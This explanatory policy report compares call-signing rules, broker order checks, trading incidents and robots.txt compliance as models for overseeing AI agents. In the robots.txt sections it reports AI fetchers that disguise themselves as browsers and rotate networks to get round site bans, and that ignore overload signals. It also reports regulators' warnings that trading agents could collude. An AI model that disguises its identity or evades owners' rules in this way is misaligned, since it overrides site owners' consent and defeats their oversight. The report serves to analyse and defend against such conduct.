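The caller's side supplies the number that appears on a telephone's screen. A company may legitimately show its main number on calls from any of its desks, but a fraudster can show a bank's number, which is called spoofing. In 2019 Congress passed a law against illegal automated calls, or robocalls, and the FCC required large carriers (telephone companies) to start signing calls by the end of June 2021, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR is the internet engineers' standard for a signed token, and SHAKEN is the telephone industry's standard for using it.

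Suppose a bank calls a customer about a suspicious payment. On a modern network, the call begins with a connection request sent as an internet message. The bank's carrier checks who is calling and whether that caller may use the number on display. It creates a token containing both phone numbers, the time and a letter that shows how much the carrier knows about the caller and its right to use the number. The carrier signs the token with its private key and attaches it to the message, along with the web address of a certificate containing the carrier's public key.

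The message may pass through several other carriers before it reaches the customer's carrier. That carrier fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and tests the signature. It also compares the token with the call. If a fraudster copies the bank's token onto a call to somebody else, the numbers don't match, and if he reuses it later, the time is wrong. The result goes into the carrier's filtering software, which may let the call through, label it as a likely scam or block it.

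The letter is the attestation, which in telephony means a carrier's statement about its customer and the customer's right to the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed in May, explains the three levels. The percentages below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software and measures the calls that reach hundreds of carriers using that software.

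| Level | What the signing carrier states | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

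None of the levels depends on what the caller says, so a scammer who rents a number under his own name qualifies for an A.

A carrier also needs permission to sign, under conditions set by an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority. A carrier must file revenue data with the FCC, have a company code, and appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers describe what they do to stop illegal calls. It then receives a credential that lets it obtain certificates. The authority's report, STI-GA (2026), counts more than 1,900 participating carriers. More than 550 joined in 2025, after the FCC stopped letting carriers use another company's certificate. The FCC complains that the conditions don't include checking whether an applicant is a legitimate business.

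### How many calls arrive signed

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025 before recovering. The three levels in the table add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.

A lower attestation level indicates a greater risk, and a call at level C is nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as one at level A. But level A is so common that it still includes many robocalls. Out of 10,000 calls at the August rates, about 3,380 have level A attestation, and 54 of those are robocalls. Another 22 robocalls have level B and 62 have level C, so about two in five of the robocalls at these three levels have the highest attestation.

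Figures for illegal calls are worse. The FCC cites an estimate by Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, that 48% of illegal calls have an A. It also cites a finding by ZipDX, a telephone company that tracks robocalls, that the originating carrier had signed about 65% of the calls that investigators traced to their source. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Every A in that sample was false, whereas the Numeracle and ZipDX figures include callers who had the right to use their numbers.

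### Old networks, foreign calls and careless carriers

The signature travels only over internet-based networks. Older telephone exchanges use a signalling system that can't carry it, so a call that crosses even one of them loses its signature. If a later carrier puts the call back on a modern network, it can sign the call again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know the caller. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarizes submissions to the FCC from 13 parties, eight of which name these older stretches of network as a weakness.

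Small carriers have more of the old equipment. TNS, another company that sells call filtering, found that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of those between smaller ones, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*. A carrier can sign a call, as the rules require, and then send it by an old route that removes the signature. TransNexus suspects that some carriers do this deliberately "to launder their identity" from their calls, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025). The FCC has proposed banning such routing when a modern route is available. It also wants carriers to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet links, with exceptions for emergency calls.

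Calls from abroad enter through gateway carriers in the United States. A gateway must sign an unsigned call that displays an American number, but only at level C, which identifies the gateway rather than the foreign caller. The FCC's proposed blocking rule would not apply to gateways, because foreign carriers may send them legitimate calls without signatures. Fraudsters can also avoid the gateway by using a SIM box, a rack of mobile SIM cards that makes internet calls from overseas look to the mobile carrier like local calls from its own subscribers. TNS names SIM boxes as one reason to trust level A less.

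The best-known case of careless signing dates from January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of these calls, although the displayed number was spoofed. It had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers with which the customer had a verified link. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC now proposes that carriers should no longer rely on such a promise, and should give an A only if they assigned the number themselves or have seen a certificate from the carrier that did.

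Honest carriers sometimes lack the information too. A business may rent its numbers from one carrier and place its calls through another, or it may buy service from a reseller whose supplier doesn't know the business exists. The industry standard left each carrier to decide what counts as a right to use a number, assuming that carriers would want to protect their reputations. Numeracle points out that carriers earn money from the volume of calls, not the integrity of those calls. Among the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A in August 2026.

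Strict attestation can also harm honest callers. Convo, which provides sign-language relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its carrier planned to give its users' calls a C attestation. Filters might then block those calls or mark them as spam, even though Convo's users are real people registered with the service.

### Punishing the carriers that vouch for callers

A signature is most useful for tracing a bad call after it has been made. Investigators can go straight to the carrier that signed the call instead of asking each carrier in turn who handed it over. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, so cutting off a small number of companies could prevent many such calls. But someone has to cut them off, and consumer advocates told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting traffic from SK Teleco even though investigators had repeatedly identified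 it as a source of scam calls.

The FCC's strongest sanction is removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers may accept calls only from companies listed there, so a company that loses its listing can't reach American telephones. On 2 September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies that had failed to correct their filings after being ordered to, and gave all other carriers two days to start blocking their calls. A faulty filing is much easier to prove than complicity in fraud, but a careful fraudster can file correctly. In November, 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for improving the database, as Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reported.

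Removal doesn't always last. In December 2024 the FCC ordered more than 2,000 registrations removed. STI-GA looked for the same companies among the carriers allowed to sign calls and found only 52 possible matches. By the end of 2025 it had revoked the credentials of seven. Some of the others had a second registration under the name of an owner or affiliate, and some had corrected their filings and registered again.

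STI-GA can also withdraw a carrier's permission to sign. It did so 99 times in 2025 for unpaid fees and 99 times for missing revenue data, which it uses to calculate the fees. According to the FCC, it has permanently revoked credentials on its own initiative only for these two reasons. It has acted against some carriers after FCC enforcement, and it says that others corrected their violations. The carriers run and fund STI-GA, which may partly explain its leniency.

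The FCC's May proposals would make the carriers police each other. Before accepting traffic from another carrier, a company would have to collect its real street address, identity documents for its owners and managers, and its record of investigations. STI-GA would carry out the same checks before letting a carrier sign. This is partly a defence against Sybil attacks, since a banned carrier can return as a new company. The smallest carriers pay STI-GA a fee of only $450 for 2026, so the fee alone won't deter anyone, but a fresh set of owners with clean records is harder to get. The FCC has also started to exclude some companies as a group. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers, partly because of concerns about espionage, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

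The FCC argues that checking carriers is more practical than checking callers, because its database lists 10,872 carriers while the country has 471 million telephone connections. The same reasoning favours holding an agent's operator responsible instead of vetting every user. As with calls, a signature on an agent's request would show an airline only who sent it. An operator that charges for each task, like a carrier that charges for each call, also has a motive to accept customers and vouch for them.

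The airline could respond by keeping its own records of disputed payments and abandoned reservations for each operator, and giving operators with bad records lower rate limits. ZipDX similarly recommends that carriers score each signer by how often people want the calls it signs. The airline could do this without a regulator or an industry body, but new operators would start with no record.

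## Stock exchanges: checks on automated orders before they reach the market

Much of the trading on American stock exchanges already comes from autonomous programs. They decide what to buy, when and at what price, and some send more than a thousand orders a second, so no person could approve each one. Since 2011 brokers have had to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange. A broker is legally responsible for all trading under its name, whereas telephone carriers are rarely penalized for vouching for scam calls.

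### How an order reaches an exchange

Only registered broker-dealers, called brokers here, can be members of an American stock exchange. If a pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares at no more than $50 each, it sends the order to a broker. The broker's computers check the order, add the broker's identifier and pass it to the exchange, which can match it with an offer to sell at $50 or less.

Checks take time, and fast traders compete over millionths of a second. Some brokers therefore let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's systems. The industry called this sponsored access, and "unfiltered" or "naked" access if nothing checked the orders on the way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, learned that some brokers relied only on their customers' assurances about controls. Such a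 broker might not know which orders were being sent under its identifier, and it had no way to stop them.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

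The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and it took effect in stages during 2011. The rule ended unfiltered access by requiring automated checks on every order before it reaches an exchange.

The broker must set a credit limit for each customer, based on the customer's finances and trading habits, and a similar limit for its own trading. Orders count towards the limit when the customer places them, even if they never lead to a trade. A customer with a $1 million limit and $900,000 of open orders can't place another for $150,000. Some trading strategies involve placing many orders but completing few trades, so a broker may count open orders at less than their full value if it has a reliable model of how many will be filled.

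The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes. Suppose a clerk wants to order 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit wouldn't catch the error, but a comparison with the current share price would. Other checks block duplicate orders, orders during a trading halt, and orders for securities that the customer isn't allowed to trade.

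These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a trading firm can't run them on itself, with a narrow exception for firms that are also registered brokers. The broker has to review its controls every year, and its chief executive has to certify them.

Some firms told the SEC that exchanges should check orders, because exchanges could treat all orders alike. The SEC let exchanges add their own checks but kept the duty on brokers. That seems right for credit limits, since a broker knows its customer's finances and can add up the customer's orders across exchanges. A broker that enforces a $1 million limit separately at five exchanges can allow only $200,000 at each, even if the customer uses just one of them.

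Checks on single orders can't detect most market manipulation. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. A spoofer's order looks like any other, so brokers search trading records for spoofing afterwards.

### Testing, kill functions and order-to-trade ratios in Europe

The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, also ban unfiltered access, and they regulate the trading programs themselves. A firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market and check that it works with the exchange's systems. A designated manager approves its release, and it starts with tight limits on, for example, the number and value of its orders. Exchanges must be able to tell which algorithm produced an order and who was responsible for it.

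Firms also need a kill function, which immediately cancels all their outstanding orders on every exchange. Exchanges need one too, in case a member's systems fail.

The 2018 rules also required exchanges to limit each member's order-to-trade ratio, because every order uses the exchange's computing capacity whether or not it leads to a trade. The ratio is the number of order messages divided by the number of trades, minus one. A firm that sends 5,000 messages about a share and completes 50 trades has a ratio of 99. A firm can therefore send many messages as long as it also trades often. Airlines already track a similar ratio, searches per booking, and could use it to limit agents that search constantly and never buy.

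### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this router placed millions of unintended orders.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

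Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started Power Peg without its counter, and it kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

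Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers start running Power Peg as well.

Knight checked orders for mistakes before they reached the router, but the error happened inside the router. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could stop orders. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had gone through, and depended on a person to notice a problem. Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect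 a faulty system from the market.

AI agents also need a final check on their actions, run outside the software that might fail. An operator that checks only the user's instruction won't notice if the agent carries it out 1,000 times.

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year. Knight's review had concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

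### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

Ten years later a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the result was a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus 1. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale.

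The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by limits the trader couldn't override | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
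| Suspended while the algorithm was selling | 242 | $163bn |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold, in parts of 283 orders | – | $1.4bn |

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket before the selling started but let through $189 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell. The software had limits for each stock but no firm limit on the basket's total. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the entire basket.

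A person did approve the order, but the pop-up listing 711 warnings showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. One click dismissed every warning the trader was allowed to override. Agents that ask their users to confirm each action risk the same outcome, because people who see many warnings tend to stop reading them.

The algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. The trader noticed the error before either of the two teams monitoring the trades raised it. One team hadn't escalated the 284 alerts it received, and the other team's software had filtered most of them out. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% during the incident, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

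The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, also faulted Citigroup's testing in its *Final Notice* (2024). The firm had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, the case was the Authority's first action under its algorithmic trading rules.

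### Circuit breakers for the whole market

Some harm doesn't show up in any single order. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered, as the SEC noted when it adopted Rule 15c3-5. A later report by the SEC and the futures regulator traced much of the crash to a fund company's sale of about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to make up 9% of trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, disputed that this one sale caused the crash.

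The fund company could afford its trades, and each order was small and close to the market price, so checks on individual orders would probably have let them all through. Futures prices stopped falling after CME's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far. American exchanges already had one for the whole market, but it didn't trigger because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and the threshold was 10%. Under the current version, introduced in 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Separate price bands can pause trading in a single stock.

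The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Circuit breakers can make a fall worse, because investors who expect a halt rush to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker with thresholds of 5% and 7%. It ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it.

A halt at least stops buyers and sellers together. Solar inverters that all switch off at 50.2 Hz remove only supply.

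### AI agents as retail traders

Until recently, mainly professional firms ran autonomous programs on exchanges. In 2026 American brokers began inviting ordinary customers to connect AI agents to their accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches by the brokers Public in March, Robinhood in May and SoFi in June, along with a version from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

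Robinhood (2026) has customers open a separate account, fund it and connect an agent of their choice. The agent can place orders only in that account, but LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that the agent can read the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts. Customers can choose to approve each trade or let the agent act alone, and they can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's terms put all the risk on the customer and state that the company doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

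The order checks still apply despite this disclaimer. Rule 15c3-5 covers any order that a broker sends to an exchange, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, so an agent's order for 2 shares at $2,000 should fail just as a clerk's would. But the rule doesn't require a check that the customer wanted the trade. If an agent misreads a news story and puts the whole account into one company, its order is still valid. The separate account limits the loss to the money in it, as long as the agent can't borrow money or trade products that can lose more than they cost.

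Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, and five colleagues sent the SEC 13 questions about such services in June. They asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties, whether the SEC requires safeguards such as order-size limits, and whether agents with similar training might all trade the same way. They wanted answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had already written in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its existing rules apply to AI agents and that it was adding no new ones.

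Fraud law may need more revision than the order checks. LexBlog notes that American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, and that it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic.

In India, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the market regulator SEBI, sets rules for retail traders' algorithms in general. According to a summary by TaxGuru, every algorithmic order must carry a unique identifier, and investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they exceed a set number of orders per second. SEBI postponed the start more than once after brokers and software vendors asked for more time.

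Central bankers are more worried about many agents acting together. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June that agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Her colleague Jonathan Hall warned in November that agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research in which AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. A broker that sees only its own customers' orders would probably miss such coordination, because each order could be within its limits.

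St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, partly because an agent might go rogue. Large brokers are cautious too. Morgan Stanley planned to test assistants that suggest strategies to clients but can't make portfolio decisions, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026).

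### Why brokers can enforce limits and websites mostly can't

Rule 15c3-5 works partly because there are few ways to reach an American stock exchange. Every order must go through a member, and members need a licence that the SEC can take away. On the web, by contrast, any computer can send a request to any public site. Cloudflare's network is the closest the web has to a shared checkpoint, but most websites don't use it. An agent's operator needs no licence, and a user can run an agent on a laptop without an operator.

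Brokers also have a strong reason to check orders because they are liable for them. Knight had to pay for the shares its router bought, and its trading loss was nearly 40 times the SEC's penalty. By contrast, if an AI agent reserves 1,000 airline seats and abandons them, the airline bears the cost and the agent's operator may lose nothing.

Orders have a standard format as well. Each one names a security, a quantity and usually a price, so a simple program can calculate the order's value and compare its price with the market price in a tiny fraction of a second. Web requests share a technical format, but every site designs its own forms, so an outside checker can't easily tell that a particular request buys a €340 ticket.

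The lack of liability is probably the most important of these gaps and the easiest to narrow. An airline could reserve its fastest access for operators that agree to pay for abandoned bookings. It could do this without a new law or a common format, although small operators might struggle to offer a credible guarantee.

Unlike the rest of the web, card payments already pass through licensed banks in a standard format. Robinhood uses this for a credit card that it launched alongside its trading service. The agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit set by the customer. A €200 limit would have blocked the €340 ticket to Berlin, but it would still have allowed a €180 flight on the wrong day.

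## robots.txt: rules that crawlers may ignore

A website owner can post rules for automated visitors in a text file called robots.txt. The rules are mainly for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for search engines and AI companies. A crawler is supposed to read the file before it fetches anything else, but robots.txt can't stop a crawler that ignores it, because the server sends the page anyway. A broker, by contrast, can stop a bad order before it reaches a stock exchange.

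### A text file from 1994

The Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed the file on a mailing list in 1994, as Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* recounts. Some early crawlers requested pages so fast that they overwhelmed small servers. The novelist Charles Stross, then a programmer, says he provoked the proposal by accidentally overwhelming Koster's server this way. The convention remained informal until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309.

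An airline's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Allow: /booking/help
Crawl-delay: 30
```

Each group of rules starts with the name of a crawler. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, must not fetch anything, because every path on the site begins with "/". The asterisk covers all crawlers that the file doesn't name. They must stay out of the booking pages but may fetch the help page, because the longer of two matching rules wins. They should also wait 30 seconds between requests. The delay isn't part of RFC 9309, but many sites ask for one.

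Under the standard, a crawler that requests robots.txt and gets a "forbidden" reply may treat the site as having no restrictions. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026), a survey of the 10,000 most popular sites, at first counted 715 sites that gave this reply as banning every AI crawler. Correcting the mistake lowered its figure for the share of sites that ban GPTBot from 25.2% to 16.8%.

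A robots.txt file can't verify a crawler's identity. A crawler states its name in the user-agent header, a line of text sent with each request, and any program can write "GPTBot" or "Chrome" there. The file also can't enforce its rules, and RFC 9309 itself warns that they are not a form of access authorisation. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) points out that the file's vocabulary is too small for an owner to permit indexing but refuse training, or to state a price.

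### Why search engines obeyed

Search engines obeyed robots.txt because they needed access to websites. Sites let crawlers read their pages, and in return the search engines sent them visitors who saw advertisements or bought tickets. A search engine that ignored the rules risked losing access to pages it wanted to list. Violations would also have been easy to notice, since the forbidden pages would have appeared in its results.

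AI companies send back far fewer visitors. Cloudflare publishes the number of pages each company's crawlers request for every visitor the company refers to a site. In mid-2026 this was about 5 for Google, 190 for Perplexity, several hundred for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic, according to Chowdhury. Anthropic's figure had been around 70,900 in one week of June 2025. These ratios exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because visits from mobile apps often don't show where the visitor came from. But collecting training data gives a company no reason to send visitors back, and a site's owner can't easily tell whether a model learned from a particular page.

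Answer engines, which write a reply instead of listing links, reduce visits to websites even from search. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of searches without one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

Publishers responded by adding more bans to robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used archived copies of these files to show that the share of reputable news sites that banned at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites had such a ban, so crawlers that obey robots.txt may collect a less reliable sample of the web.

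Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* found that 12.7% of top sites ban AI crawlers by name, while another 27.2% ban all bots, including AI crawlers. A ban can hurt the site that imposes it. PPC Land reports a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### What bots did on a university's websites

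Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Duke University ran the most detailed test of whether bots obey robots.txt. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, they collected 40 days of logs from 36 of the university's websites. The logs contained about 3.9 million requests and included 130 bots that declared a known name and many that didn't.

For the main experiment, the researchers changed one busy site's robots.txt every two weeks. The original file, which served as the baseline, put only three unimportant areas off limits. The next set a 30-second wait between requests for all bots. Another limited most bots to a single section of the site, and the strictest banned them from every page. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two files at the university's request.

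The researchers measured compliance differently for each file. For the file that set a delay, they measured the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the file that allowed a single section, they measured the share of requests that went to that section or to robots.txt. For the total ban, they measured the share of requests that went to robots.txt, the only request still permitted. The percentages below give more weight to bots that made more requests.

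| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers (search marketing) | 65% | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% | 67% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% | 64% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% | 56% |
| Fetchers (e.g. link previews) | 93% | 28% | 38% | 53% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% | 44% |
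| Intelligence gatherers | 81% | 37% | 9% | 43% |
| Other | 49% | 12% | 2% | 22% |
| Headless browsers (no visible window) | 4% | 28% | 1% | 15% |
| All | 62% | 31% | 26% | 40% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey strict rules less often than mild ones. The overall averages support this, but the delay rule was easy to pass. A bot that visited only once counted as obeying it, and many bots already waited 30 seconds between visits under the original robots.txt.

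Individual bots also varied widely around these averages. During the total ban, OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Amazon's Amazonbot and some lesser-known crawlers, such as Huawei's PetalBot, requested only robots.txt. ByteDance's Bytespider scored 3% and Apple's Applebot scored 4%, although Apple, unlike ByteDance, promises to obey robots.txt. The row for AI assistants covers only ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. It fully respected the total ban but mostly ignored the limit to one section.

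In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of the 47 bots never requested robots.txt. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week, so a new ban could go unnoticed for a long time.

Some of the disobedience may have come from impostors. The exemption for Googlebot, Google's search crawler, gave other bots a reason to impersonate it. To look for spoofing, Kim and colleagues checked which network each request came from. If more than 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as suspicious. They found suspicious requests under well-known names such as Googlebot and GPTBot, but not many. They flagged 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits and 381 of the 15,132 by Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. Duke's own filters had probably stopped other impostors before they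 reached the logs. Spoofing could explain why an obedient bot scored slightly below 100%, but not why so many bots scored close to zero.

### Perplexity's undeclared crawler

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to evade robots.txt. Cloudflare had set up new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all bots from them. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, it described their contents. According to Cloudflare, Perplexity switched to undeclared user agents and rotated between networks to fetch pages that its declared crawler couldn't. The undeclared crawler looked like Chrome on a Mac and made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped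 crawling.

Perplexity called the accusation a publicity stunt. It said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a cloud browser company, for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling, because it acts for that user and doesn't store the page to train a model.

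Misattribution could explain the millions of requests, but not how the contents of the test sites got into Perplexity's answers. The second argument is stronger, since Cloudflare's staff started those fetches themselves by asking about the sites, but it doesn't explain why the fetcher was disguised. A company that believes its fetcher is entitled to access a page can identify the fetcher openly and let the site's operator decide whether to allow it. Cloudflare also has a strong commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells protection against crawlers.

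### Does the file apply when a person asks?

OpenAI has since adopted a similar position. On 9 December 2025 it removed the promise to obey robots.txt from its documentation for ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land. OpenAI now says there that the rules "may not apply" because a user starts each visit. In March 2026 Google listed one of its own agents among the fetchers that generally ignore the file for the same reason. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all its bots obey the file, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for Claude's users.

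This dispute matters more for AI agents than any question about training data. An agent nearly always acts at someone's request, so if the exemption holds, robots.txt hardly applies to agents.

Supporters of the exemption argue that an assistant, like a browser, is just another way to read a page that the owner has already made public. Nobody expects Chrome to check robots.txt when a person clicks a link, and a blind person's screen reader doesn't check it either. RFC 9309 sets rules for crawlers, which it describes as automatic clients, and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers.

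The case against it is that the page goes to software, and the person may never see it. The site's owner loses the visit and any advertising income. One question can also lead to far more requests than one person would make. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a single question set off between 10 and 40 fetches.

Their own experiments, run between September and November 2026, add a further objection. They set up two websites and asked AI services about pages on them. Each page's address included a tag for the service being tested, so the server's log showed which service had caused each request. Each page also contained a code that nobody could guess, which showed whether an answer came from the page. They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through their developer interfaces. They left Google out of this part because its tool gave unreliable results,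 and they tested ten consumer apps separately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the fetcher gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser on a Mac |
| Typical page requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Reads robots.txt | No | Yes | None observed |
| Time before answers reflected a changed page | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |

Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User. They couldn't have recognised one from xAI, because its fetcher is disguised as a browser and uses a new internet address for almost every request. Only one of the ten consumer apps clearly read the file before fetching its first page.

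The two test sites didn't ban any crawlers, so the study can only show which crawlers read robots.txt, not whether they obey it. A company could consult a copy of the file collected by another of its crawlers, but OpenAI probably doesn't, since it says the rules may not apply.

The last row of the table weakens the comparison with a browser, because all three companies kept the pages they fetched and used them to answer other customers' questions. A fetch that starts with one person's question can serve many people, as a search engine's stored copy does, while the website receives only one request. It is therefore hard to accept that the fetch belongs to the user alone. The comparison seems better suited to an agent that books a flight, because the airline gets a customer and the page is of little use to anyone else.

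None of the three services slowed down on request either. When the test sites replied that they were overloaded and asked for a ten-second pause, OpenAI retried too early or gave up, Anthropic gave up, and xAI kept sending several requests at once. A grid code for agents would depend on this overload signal.

### Why published bypass rates differ

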